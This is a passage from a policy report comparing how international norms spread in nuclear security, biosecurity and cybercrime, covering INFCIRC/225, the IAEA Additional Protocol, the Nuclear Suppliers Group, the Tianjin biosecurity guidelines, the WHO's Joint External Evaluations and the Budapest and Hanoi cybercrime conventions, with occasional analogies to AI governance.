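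Such flexibility makes a standard easier to adopt but leaves gaps. In 1997, experts from 19 countries described their national practices. Ten countries thought terrorists might try to acquire their material, five worried about ordinary theft and five about sabotage, and only Russia and the United States worried about all three. Bunn argues against leaving these decisions to each state because thieves go wherever protection is weakest, and a bomb made from one country's plutonium may explode in another. But nonbinding advice can still have some influence. A Japanese expert told a 1999 meeting that the new recommendations on threats and exercises could lead Japan to change its rules.

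### From advice to obligation

INFCIRC/225 gained legal force when governments wrote its first revision into national regulations and supply agreements, and when negotiators used it to set the levels of protection in the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Mangan and Kessler, who worked at an American weapons laboratory and the US State Department, describe that revision as the accepted international standard.

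The convention's preamble begins with every state's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which must have reassured countries that suspected the rich ones of hoarding it. Its scope was narrow, though. Some negotiators refused to let it cover anything except civilian material in international transport, and it provided for no inspections. It had 64 parties in late 1999, and more than 160 states have now joined.

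In 1998 the United States proposed extending the convention to material inside each country. Under its draft, protection "shall at a minimum" be comparable to INFCIRC/225, and governments would report on their measures every five years. The draft included no inspections. Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom replied that it was "inopportune" to consider a revision at all. All five held civilian plutonium that the rules would have covered, and four had already agreed to take INFCIRC/225 into account when handling it. The United States then asked only that states give INFCIRC/225 "due consideration", and dropped the regular reports.

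This episode comes closer than most real cases to changing one thing at a time. The proposal kept the same recommendations and host but would have changed mainly the recommendations' legal force, and that was enough to lose support. The objectors were American allies, so distrust of a rival cannot explain their refusal. Russia met similar resistance to the draft UN convention on nuclear terrorism that it proposed in 1996. Its draft would have made parties pass laws to ensure physical protection, and a working group changed this to making "every effort" to adopt appropriate measures.

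States eventually broadened the narrow convention. In May 2001 an expert meeting found "a clear need to strengthen the international physical protection regime", according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, an account by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry. States adopted an amendment in 2005, and it came into force in 2016. It covers civilian material in domestic use and storage and sets out fundamental principles, which parties must apply as far as is reasonable and practicable. More than 130 states have accepted it. The experts had recommended an amendment four months before the attacks of September 2001, though the attacks may have made governments readier to complete it.

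Sales contracts had more effect on practice. *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, a US policy speech published by the New Paradigms Forum, explains that American law requires every civil nuclear cooperation agreement to bind the partner to physical protection standards and IAEA safeguards. A government that wants American reactor technology has to accept these terms, whatever it thinks of the United States. ISO 9000 spread because buyers demanded certificates, whereas here the sellers made the demands. According to Bunn, however, many export agreements only asked the customer to give weight to the recommendations, and few provided for anyone to check whether it did.

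American officials also led the work on the fifth revision, which the IAEA released in 2011. In *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, Matthew Bunn, Laura Holgate and colleagues call it a significant improvement, partly because it was the first to recommend protecting digital security systems. Lackner's paper contributes to the next revision, now under way.

### Inspections by the IAEA

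After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while accepting IAEA inspections of the facilities it declared. The agency's board responded in 1997 by approving a model for an Additional Protocol, which each state negotiates with the agency on top of its basic safeguards agreement. The basic agreement mainly lets inspectors check declared material, while the protocol widens their access to information and sites so that they can also look for undeclared activities (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021). Baker and colleagues similarly divide the work of AI inspectors into checking what has been declared and looking for what has not.

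The protocol is intrusive but has spread widely. The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons. The other six were India and the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that Somalia and Guinea had joined the 138, making 140. Those 140 are about three quarters of the world's states without nuclear weapons.

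Verification lags behind adoption. Once a state has both agreements, the IAEA can work towards its fullest assurance, the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency has drawn that conclusion for 75 states, or 54 percent of those that have accepted the checks, and is still evaluating the evidence for the other 63. A pending evaluation does not mean that a state is hiding something.

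The protocol is also less demanding for most members than its inspection powers suggest. Guinea and Somalia, for example, have little or no nuclear material, so accepting inspections was almost no burden for them. By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, the protocol is shallow for these countries but deep for one that enriches uranium.

Several of the states that matter more do not apply an Additional Protocol. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* lists Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria among the countries that have a safeguards agreement but no protocol. Iran signed one in 2003, applied it from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped in February 2021 because the United States had left the deal.

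The objection to the Additional Protocol is mainly about equality. The NPT allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and obliges the rest to accept safeguards. States that resist the protocol see it as a further burden on the countries that are already inspected. They also want a clear distinction between legal duties and voluntary steps. Hiroshima for Peace records one position that voluntary undertakings "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards. South Africa, which has had one since 2002, supports universal adoption but insists that the protocol remain voluntary.

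The European Union, by contrast, describes safeguards agreements and protocols together as the "current verification standard". Promoters of neutral best practice would probably find the word "standard" reassuring, but Brazil's position treats it as a threat, because a practice that everyone calls standard becomes hard to refuse. AI developers outside the United States and Britain could well react similarly to a voluntary test if its creators start calling it a global standard.

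Brazil does accept intrusive inspection by a joint agency that it runs with Argentina. The agency has carried out more than 3,600 inspections in the two countries, over 350 of them unannounced. Acharya's norm subsidiarity therefore fits Brazil's refusal better than a simple dislike of being checked, although mutual inspection also gives each neighbour something in return.

A state that proposes a norm may be able to answer the charge of discrimination by accepting a small, visible share of the burden it asks others to carry. In 1967 many governments, including American allies, criticised the proposed treaty article on safeguards for states without nuclear weapons. The United States kept its name on the proposal and offered one of its own nuclear power plants for inspection. Bunn, a sympathetic witness who took part in the negotiations, believed that the offer helped to win acceptance, particularly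 among the allies.

### The suppliers' club

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using materials and technology it had acquired for peaceful purposes. The following year, several exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on rules for nuclear trade. People soon called them the London Club, but the official name is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group currently has 48 member countries, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Members follow voluntary guidelines, which include requiring IAEA safeguards on their exports. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, members agreed to apply their restrictions to all states, whereas an earlier suppliers' committee had covered only those outside the NPT.

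Neither the buyers nor their neighbours had a vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Politics of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Sial, 2016), published in a Pakistani newspaper, notes that critics have called the group a "denial regime" and a "cartel". The United States gave these critics another argument in 2008, when it lobbied for an exemption for India, which had never joined the NPT. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* treats this as selective support that raises tension in the region. Exporters can defend the exemption as a way to bring India closer to the rules, but it makes the rules much harder to present as technical and impartial.

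Reitmann (2023), in *Reforming the 'London Club'*, thinks the group's main problem is its image. China, with Russian support, launched a UN General Assembly resolution that presented export controls as being in conflict with development. Reitmann replies that the exports EU members denied in 2020 amounted to 0.03 percent of their total exports. This evidence is weaker than it looks because total exports include goods that never needed a licence, and the denials leave out sales that companies did not pursue because they expected refusal.

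Non-members can adhere to the guidelines by writing to the head of the IAEA, which publishes the letters in its information circulars. In 2023 Reitmann found no complete list of those who had done so, and anyone promoting wide adherence might start by making one. Small states matter to the group even when they export nothing nuclear, because smugglers can ship goods through them. The smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan reportedly used more than 30 shipping points.

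The suppliers' guidelines and INFCIRC/225 are both published under the IAEA's name. This did little to protect the suppliers from being called a cartel, because everyone could see who wrote the rules and who could change them. The group has since admitted China, South Africa and Mexico, which has weakened the criticism but not ended it. Still, the suppliers did not need their customers' approval. A buyer who objected to the rules had to meet them anyway or find a seller outside the group, so the guidelines could shape trade even in countries whose governments denounced them.

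### Helping a rival guard its weapons

Sometimes the only possible sponsor is an adversary. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on these locks during the Cold War, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, but declined to share them with China in the 1990s.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares governments' decisions about whether to share nuclear safety technology with rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies two factors in his cases: the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A government can share a simple idea without revealing much. Sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation, which risks exposing sensitive details about each side's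 weapons, so it takes considerable trust even when it would make both sides safer.

A recipient government also has reason for caution, because a rival that supplies the locks for its nuclear weapons might be able to lock it out of them. Removing the supplier's name would make this worse, because a lock of unknown origin is more alarming than an American one. It helps to share the principle behind the lock and let the recipient's engineers build their own.

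Past cooperation does not guarantee further sharing. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Chinese and American scientists began working together on nuclear matters after the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, but experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, in a dialogue that began in 2018. Professional networks of the kind Haas studied can outlast a dispute between governments, though they cannot commit either government to anything.

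RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same history. It says earlier contact between experts made cooperation on weapon locks possible, but warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also advance Chinese capabilities. It therefore leans towards cooperation on risk management protocols and incident reporting rather than technical cooperation. Ding's argument about complexity supports this, because a reporting form reveals much less than a method that a developer has to demonstrate on its own model. But reporting forms are easy to adopt without changing anything else.

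### Accidents, hosts and incentives

The table sets out the main facts about the practices that spread beyond a single pair of countries.

| Practice | Preceding shock | Host | Uptake | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor peer review | Chernobyl | WANO | More than 125 members | Other operators, in confidence |
| INFCIRC/225 as advice | No single event | IAEA | A reference point for many national rules and contracts | Invited reviewers |
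| Convention on physical protection | No single event | IAEA | More than 160 parties | No inspectors |
| Additional Protocol | Iraq's secret programme | IAEA | 140 states without nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors |
| Supplier guidelines | India's 1974 test | The suppliers | 48 members, plus other adherents | Exporting governments, and IAEA inspectors for safeguards |

Shocks explain the timing of adoption fairly well, with reactor peer review the strongest example. They seem to work best when the danger is visible and the adopters fear sharing the blame. By September 1999 the IAEA had listed 138 incidents of illicit trafficking in nuclear material, yet the five European governments still asked for studies of how likely trafficking was. Shocks also did not determine what states would accept. Chernobyl led to confidential visits, while Iraq's deception led to a right to look for hidden facilities.

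The IAEA hosted recommendations that most states accepted, a narrow treaty that they joined slowly, and inspections that some still refuse, so its neutrality cannot explain the differences in uptake. Its neutrality probably did make inspections possible in the first place, since few governments would have opened undeclared sites to American officials. WANO's Moscow office and the joint agency of Brazil and Argentina also suggest that adopters care more about having a stake in the host institution than about its neutrality.

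Incentives matter most for states that find a practice burdensome, which fits the treaty data on assistance. But adoption can end when the reward does. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol after the United States left the nuclear deal under which Iran had agreed to apply it, and the IAEA could not draw any conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

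Saudi Arabia's July 2026 agreement with the United States would allow it to enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology, but does not require the Additional Protocol, which exists because Iraq had sites that it did not declare. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, as calling the protocol the "ideal setup", though he expects the agency to get very similar powers over enrichment, uranium conversion and reprocessing. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, but only at sites that Saudi Arabia has declared.

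## Biological cases: the Tianjin guidelines and the WHO's country evaluations

Biological weapons have no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It had 189 members by May 2025, according to Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025). Members have never agreed on a way to verify compliance, and in 2022 the unit that supports the convention had three staff.

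The ban is also hard to check because it depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen in the types and quantities that vaccine research needs, but not to make a weapon. An inspector would have to judge what the pathogen is for as well as measure how much there is.

In the 1990s members began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. By 2001 they had two drafts, a "rolling text" and a "composite text" meant to bridge the remaining gaps. The United States rejected the whole effort that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the measures would not give confidence that states were complying and would put American security and companies' confidential information at risk. Several non-aligned states also complained about how the composite text was put together, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review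 Conference and some reflections* (2023).

The talks already had a neutral host and authors from dozens of countries. A different label would not have answered the American objections, which were about what inspectors could find and what else they might learn. The non-aligned states objected to the authorship, and the chair might have satisfied them by giving them more of the drafting.

Verification remained a minor part of the convention's work for the next two decades, and members spent more of their time on voluntary measures. In 2006 they agreed that codes of conduct for scientists were important and encouraged one another to develop them.

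### How the Tianjin guidelines came about

Work on a model code for biologists began in 2015, and China and Pakistan submitted a joint paper to the convention's members in 2016. In 2021 three institutions used the code as a starting point for a new text: Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 140 science academies that includes the US National Academy of Sciences. They held two online workshops that spring with more than 20 participants from 15 countries, according to the Johns Hopkins center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. The US State Department funded the Johns Hopkins team's part. China's foreign ministry also supported the project (Bugos 2021, *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*). The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the result on 8 July 2021.

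The promoters renegotiated the norm with American and other authors, and with American money, but still named the document after a Chinese city. Its title, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, is the same everywhere, although the Johns Hopkins web page has a more neutral heading.

China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022) gives the full text. It has ten principles.

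| Principle | What scientists or institutions should do |
|---|---|
| Ethical standards | Use bioscience for peaceful purposes and guard against misuse |
| Laws and norms | Know and obey the relevant law, including the ban on biological weapons |
| Responsible conduct | Prevent misconduct, and be aware that research can help make weapons |
| Research participants | Protect the welfare of human and animal subjects |
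| Research management | Consider security at every stage and set up oversight |
| Education and training | Train scientists regularly in ethics, with help from other fields |
| Publishing findings | Balance the benefits of publication against possible harm |
| Public engagement | Explain the science and address people's concerns |
| Role of institutions | Keep expertise and equipment from harmful uses, and monitor risks |
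| International cooperation | Share good practice and help others respond to threats |

The words "shall" and "must" do not appear in the ten principles of the Tianjin guidelines. Institutions may adopt "elements" of the principles and adapt them to their circumstances. The guidelines contain no list of dangerous experiments, no deadline and no outside check, so a university that already trains its staff and reviews risky projects could adopt them without changing anything. Adoption would require more change at an institute with no oversight, which would have to pay for some.

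### From "endorse" to "acknowledge"

China introduced the guidelines at a meeting of the convention's experts in September 2021 and asked members to endorse them at their next Review Conference, which is normally held every five years. Many states spoke in favour, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The State Department told the journal *Arms Control Today* that the academies' endorsement was "an excellent first step" but did not comment on China's introduction of the text.

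Relations between the US and Chinese governments were already poor. A week before the meeting, US intelligence agencies had published a summary of their divided views on whether COVID-19 came from natural exposure to an infected animal or a laboratory incident. That April, the State Department had reported concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. During the same months, the US government was paying for work on the guidelines.

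In April 2022 China and Pakistan, with Brazil as co-sponsor, proposed that the Review Conference endorse the guidelines and that members then exchange experience of using them and report back at the following conference. The proposal included no other follow-up. At a side event during the conference, delegates from Brazil, Pakistan, the Philippines, Cuba and Russia backed endorsement, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *CHS experts attend BWC 9th Review Conference*. The United States also supported it.

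Even so, the final document of December 2022 does not mention the guidelines. Guthrie lists them among several items with broad support that negotiators removed while seeking consensus, along with a database for assistance and every reference to gender. *What's Next?* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, adds all mention of the COVID-19 pandemic to the list. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) calls the method "consensus by deletion".

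No published account names a state that objected to the guidelines in 2022. Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* describes a larger dispute, in which Russia wanted the conference's final document to call for further investigation of its claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine and the United States rejected. Members also abandoned their usual article-by-article review of the treaty. Delegates may have dropped the guidelines while bargaining over other matters, in which case the removal is weak evidence of what they thought of the guidelines.

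The conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and the guidelines came back in its drafts in weaker terms.

| Date | Status of the guidelines |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | China, Pakistan and Brazil propose that members "endorse" them and report on their use |
| December 2022 | No mention in the Review Conference's final document |
| October 2025 | Draft report: members "welcome" them as "one of the useful models for voluntary use" |
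| August 2026 | Draft report: members "acknowledge" them; Iran proposes "take note", the United States proposes deletion |

The October 2025 wording, from the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), drops both the word "endorse" and the proposed follow-up, an exchange of experience. Members can acknowledge or take note of guidelines they dislike, but endorsement requires approval.

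The American position changed in December 2025. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that the United States could not accept a paragraph that endorsed the Tianjin guidelines and mentioned no others. On 17 August 2026, the United States proposed deleting the sentence. China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse" and that it would go no lower than "acknowledge". Russia indicated that it disagreed with the Americans. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives no reason for the American proposal.

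That session closed on 21 August with 93.5 percent of the draft report agreed, at least provisionally. The published daily reports do not mention the guidelines again, so the sentence was still unresolved in early December 2026. The working group's tenth session, the last under its current mandate, is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*.

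 Members treat every paragraph as provisional until they accept the whole report, so even agreed wording could still fall.

### Text, name or sponsor

Nobody appears to have objected to any of the ten principles. The text has not changed since 2021, when the State Department was funding the work on it, so the wording cannot explain why the United States moved from supporting endorsement to proposing deletion.

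The only American reason on record for objecting, given in December 2025, was that the draft singled out one set of guidelines. The draft called them "one of the useful models" but named no others. Objecting to that privileged status could reflect discomfort with a Chinese name, but it need not. Other delegations were also arguing about what to list at the time. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that in February 2026 some of them opposed naming particular proposals on transparency, and that a Pakistani coordinator commended a compromise on other paragraphs for not "privileging specific initiatives".

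Guthrie treats the American reversal as an example of how national political change affects positions at the convention. The United States, under a new administration from January 2025, resisted more than a Chinese proposal. In August 2026 it questioned references to legally binding verification, opposed letting donors other than member states pay into a cooperation fund, and was the only delegation not to join a compromise on geography and gender in choosing scientific experts. A general dislike of multilateral commitments would explain this record about as well as rivalry with China does.

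The positions of two other governments complicate an explanation based on the sponsor. Iran, which is not a rival of China, wanted a weaker verb. India has long-running disputes with both China and Pakistan. A statement by its Permanent Mission named both as the sponsors and still said that the guidelines were among several proposals that "need our serious consideration". That is faint praise, but it isn't the reactive devaluation that the experiments on rival peace plans would lead one to expect.

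Delegates could have proposed listing the guidelines beside two or three others, or keeping the text under a name without a city in it. If the United States had accepted either change, that would have shown that the name or its prominence was the obstacle. But the August proposals that Guthrie records were only to change the verb or delete the sentence.

### An American assessment becomes the WHO's

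The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, require 196 states to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. For years governments assessed their own readiness by questionnaire. In February 2014 the United States and about 30 partners launched the Global Health Security Agenda to speed up progress, and the United States later promised about $1 billion to help poorer countries. The partners wrote an assessment tool, and outside experts tried it in a few countries in 2015, including Georgia, Peru, Uganda and the United Kingdom.

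Meanwhile, an Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in West Africa, and weakened confidence in self-reporting. A WHO review committee recommended adding peer review and voluntary external evaluation. In 2016 the WHO published the Joint External Evaluation tool, which merged the American-led assessment with the requirements of the regulations. The promoters changed the norm's name and host and reopened its text at the same time.

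An evaluation starts when a government requests one. Its officials first score their own country, then a team of foreign and WHO experts visits for about a week, questions them and inspects some facilities. The two sides agree on a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity) for each indicator, and the WHO publishes the report. The indicators fall into 19 technical areas. The table follows the tool's original edition.

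| Group | Technical areas |
|---|---|
| Prevent (7) | Legislation and financing; coordination; antimicrobial resistance; animal diseases that infect people; food safety; biosafety and biosecurity; immunisation |
| Detect (4) | Laboratories; surveillance; reporting; workforce |
| Respond (5) | Preparedness; emergency operations; links between health and security authorities; medical supplies and staff deployment; risk communication |
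| Other hazards (3) | Ports, airports and land crossings; chemical events; radiation emergencies |

Tanzania had the first evaluation, in February 2016, and the United States had one the same year. By early 2020, more than 100 countries had completed one, over half of the countries bound by the regulations. This is at least the third level of uptake, since governments opened their systems to outsiders and let the WHO publish their weaknesses. Reactor operators, by contrast, accept peer review on condition that the results stay confidential.

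The WHO's country evaluations are voluntary, so governments can decline them. China, Russia, India and Brazil had not had one when COVID-19 began to spread. Host governments also help set their own scores, which gives the visiting evaluators a reason to be tactful, and no one can require a second visit to check for improvement. Countries were supposed to turn the findings into national action plans. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel, reported in *A World at Risk* (2019) that there were 59 such plans and that none was fully funded.

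### Did the scores foretell COVID-19?

Haider and colleagues (2020) compared countries' scores with how soon they detected their first case and how many deaths they reported by July 2020. The scores did little to predict detection time, which depended mostly on a country's exposure to travel from China. They correlated weakly with deaths per million (0.37) and did not significantly predict them once the analysis controlled for other factors. The share of people aged 65 and over predicted deaths much better.

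Early death counts are a poor test, because countries with good laboratories find and report more of their deaths. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) partly addressed this by estimating infections and fatality rates in 177 countries and adjusting for differences such as age. Preparedness indices still showed no meaningful association with either outcome. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections.

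Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found a more favourable result for a related measure, the Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers compile without a country's consent. After adjusting for age and for deaths that governments missed, they found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. The United States was an exception, ranking first but doing far worse than its score implied. Some of Ledesma's team worked for an organisation that helps to produce the index. Haider and colleagues found that the index was closely correlated with the WHO's scores (0.82), so the result also gives some support to the WHO's evaluations.

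These studies judge the evaluations by something that was only part of their purpose. An evaluation team can establish that a country has an emergency operations centre, but not whether a president will listen to the people in it. The scores were meant to show governments which gaps to fill, so a fair test would be whether evaluated countries improved faster than similar countries that had not volunteered.

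### Why one spread and the other stalled

The WHO's country evaluations and the Tianjin guidelines each began with one side in a rivalry, the United States and China respectively. Both promoters brought in other authors and made the result voluntary. The evaluations became common practice, but after five years states have still not agreed on the wording to formally recognize the guidelines.

| | Tianjin guidelines | Joint External Evaluation |
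|---|---|---|
| First promoters | China and Pakistan | United States and partners |
| Name after rewriting | A Chinese city | The WHO's |
| Who had to agree | Every member of the convention | The country concerned |
| Money for adopters | None attached | Aid from the United States and others |
| What adopters do | Choose which elements to use | Admit outside experts and publish scores |

The WHO's evaluations spread further than the Tianjin guidelines despite demanding more of governments, so how demanding each norm is cannot explain the difference in uptake. It is harder for a government to let a foreign team examine its laboratories than to acknowledge ten principles.

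The difference in names is consistent with the claim that neutral branding widens uptake, but it is weak evidence because the two cases differ in so many other ways. The Tianjin guidelines also won support under their Chinese name wherever a body could decide without unanimity. The InterAcademy Partnership, for example, endorsed them within months of the first workshop.

The decision rule probably mattered most. A country that wanted an evaluation did not need permission from China or anyone else, whereas in Geneva any member can block a sentence. Suppose each of the convention's 189 members had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of 189, or about 15 percent. If members could instead sign up one by one, we would expect about 187 to do so. Real objections are not independent, and delegates often give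 way in return for something else, but they also block sentences to get something in return. This is how a proposal with broad support could be dropped in 2022 without anyone having attacked it.

The WHO's practical advantage over the convention was a staff that could publish a tool, recruit experts and organise visits without reopening the text each time. The convention's small support unit has no such authority. Money also helped the evaluations in poorer countries, much as assistance raised membership in the treaty data, but it doesn't explain why Japan, Australia and Finland volunteered, since they didn't need aid. Neutrality doesn't explain the difference either, because the convention also meets under UN auspices.

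Rivalry had less effect than one might expect. China and Russia stayed out of the evaluations, which is consistent with distrust of an American idea, but so did India and Brazil, and other countries went ahead regardless. Under the convention's consensus rule, similar reluctance from one large state is enough to keep a norm out of the text for everyone.

Moving a norm to an international host can also help it survive its original sponsor's withdrawal. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. Governments can still ask the WHO for an evaluation without dealing with the US government, though the team may include fewer American experts and there may be less American money to fill the gaps it finds.

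## Internet cases: two cybercrime treaties, the Tallinn Manual and routing security

Governments sometimes write nearly the same rules twice, in different international organisations. In 2001 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its own cybercrime convention, and states began signing it in Hanoi the following October. Russia proposed the UN treaty, but most of its core provisions come from the Budapest convention.

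### One core text, two treaties

Both treaties require members to outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud, to empower their police to collect electronic evidence, and to help with one another's investigations. Police need this help because a thief in one country may rob people in a second and keep the records in a third.

The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the Budapest convention on 2 June 2026, and 13 other states invited to join. The Hanoi convention has more signatures. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed it at the opening ceremony, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, puts the total at 96 by early December 2026. But only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications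 to take effect.

The Hanoi convention has more endorsements than the Budapest convention but fewer formal adoptions. But it is young, and the Budapest convention had only 48 ratifications after more than fourteen years.

| | Budapest | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Council of Europe members, the outside states that helped to draft it, and others by invitation | Any UN member |
| Offences | Nine, including copyright infringement | Eleven, including grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent |
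| Help with electronic evidence | For any crime | For the treaty's own offences and any crime that carries four years or more in prison |
| Access to data abroad without asking that country's government | Allowed if the data are public, or if someone entitled to disclose them consents | No such provision |
| Human rights | Safeguards on police powers, including proportionality | Similar safeguards, plus an article against using the treaty to suppress free expression and other freedoms |
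| Grounds for refusing help | Political offences; harm to sovereignty, security or other essential interests | Harm to sovereignty, security or other essential interests; requests that discriminate, for example by religion or political opinion |

Russia, China, Iran and India wanted the UN treaty to cover many more offences, including speech that governments consider extremist or supportive of terrorism. According to *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*, in the American law and policy journal Just Security, they failed because a coalition of democratic countries largely determined the outcome. Iran, with Russian support, then forced seven votes to try to remove human rights safeguards, and only about twenty countries voted with it each time. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, add that earlier UN crime treaties had no equivalent of the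 new treaty's article on free expression.

On paper, then, renegotiation strengthened the safeguards, but it also removed a check on who can join. Before a state outside the Council of Europe can join the Budapest convention, the Council reviews its laws, every existing party must consent, and the Council's committee of ministers must approve by a two-thirds majority. Suppose Arvenia, the invented country from earlier sections, punishes insults to its president with five years in prison. Insulting the president would then be a "serious crime" under the Hanoi convention, and Arvenia could ask other members for a critic's emails. They could refuse, but each would have to recognise that the request was an attempt to punish criticism.

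Members can also adopt the Hanoi convention selectively. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that Qatar, the first state to ratify, rejected three of the eleven offence articles, on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, as contrary to Islamic law and its own values. All three ratifying states also opted out of the clause that lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice. In the treaty data discussed earlier, outside dispute settlement was associated with more ratifications, but these first adopters declined it.

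### A Russian proposal that Russia's rivals signed

Russia circulated a draft treaty in 2017. Two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations. The United States and European governments opposed the move and wanted countries to join the Budapest convention instead. Western governments also opposed the Algerian ambassador whom Russia and its allies proposed as chair, though Propp and Kennedy-Mayo judge that she turned out to be fair-minded.

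The treaty's origin counted against it. Ukraine stayed out of the talks for political reasons, and many observers saw the project as a Russian Trojan horse. Another article in Just Security calls the treaty Russia's "baby" and treats it as part of a campaign for state control of information. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, the United States and its allies took part mainly to keep Russia and China from setting the tone.

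Human rights groups also opposed the treaty, but mostly over its content. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony* (2025) asked governments not to sign because the treaty could help them surveil human rights defenders abroad. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that defends free expression, warned that governments often use cybercrime laws to violate rights. Campaigners had raised similar objections to the Budapest convention when it was completed, so a Western origin did not prevent such criticism.

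About two thirds of the European Union's members have nevertheless signed the Hanoi convention, as have Britain, Australia and Canada. Russia got much less than it wanted. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, from an independent Russian news site, reports that Russia plans to ratify the treaty with reservations because it disagrees with some of the text. The Western signatures are the best evidence in any of these cases that renegotiation can overcome a hostile sponsor's reputation, but the evidence is limited because a signature commits a government to little, and some Western governments signed partly to influence what happens next.

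The United States, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, India and Israel were prominent participants in the negotiations but did not sign in Hanoi. Canada signed on 16 July 2026 and India on 25 September. The Dutch Treaty Database showed no signature by New Zealand, Japan or Israel at the end of September, and the United States had not signed by early December. Just Security attributes the initial refusals to internal reasons, from unfinished domestic reviews to national security. The American government distrusts multilateral agreements in general, so it is hard to say how much the treaty's Russian origin matters to it.

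Russia's campaign seems to have helped the Budapest convention, the treaty it hoped to replace. More than ten countries joined the convention during the UN talks, and fourteen joined between December 2023 and May 2026. Some of these may have joined for the training that the Council of Europe offers, and the talks gave the convention a lot of publicity.

### India's objection to the Budapest convention

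India has never joined the Budapest convention, although its 2008 amendments to the Information Technology Act brought its law largely into line with the treaty, according to Kovacs, in *India and the Budapest Convention*. The foreign ministry explained its position in a 2021 report by a committee of the Indian Parliament. It supported the treaty's aims but called it a regional initiative and had reservations about some provisions. It thought other countries had not accepted the treaty largely because it originated outside the UN. The committee was less satisfied and urged the ministry to seek entry to regional agreements.

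*Why Haven’t India and Indonesia Signed Up For Anti-Spyware Dialogue?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes India as habitually reluctant to join agreements it had no say in negotiating, such as the Paris Call, a cybersecurity declaration that Microsoft and the French government promoted.

But in 2012 India joined a tax cooperation treaty that the Council of Europe and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had written without it. Kovacs therefore reads the complaint about authorship as shorthand for objections to the Budapest convention's content. The convention contains no terrorism offence, for example, although terrorism dominates India's thinking on cybersecurity.

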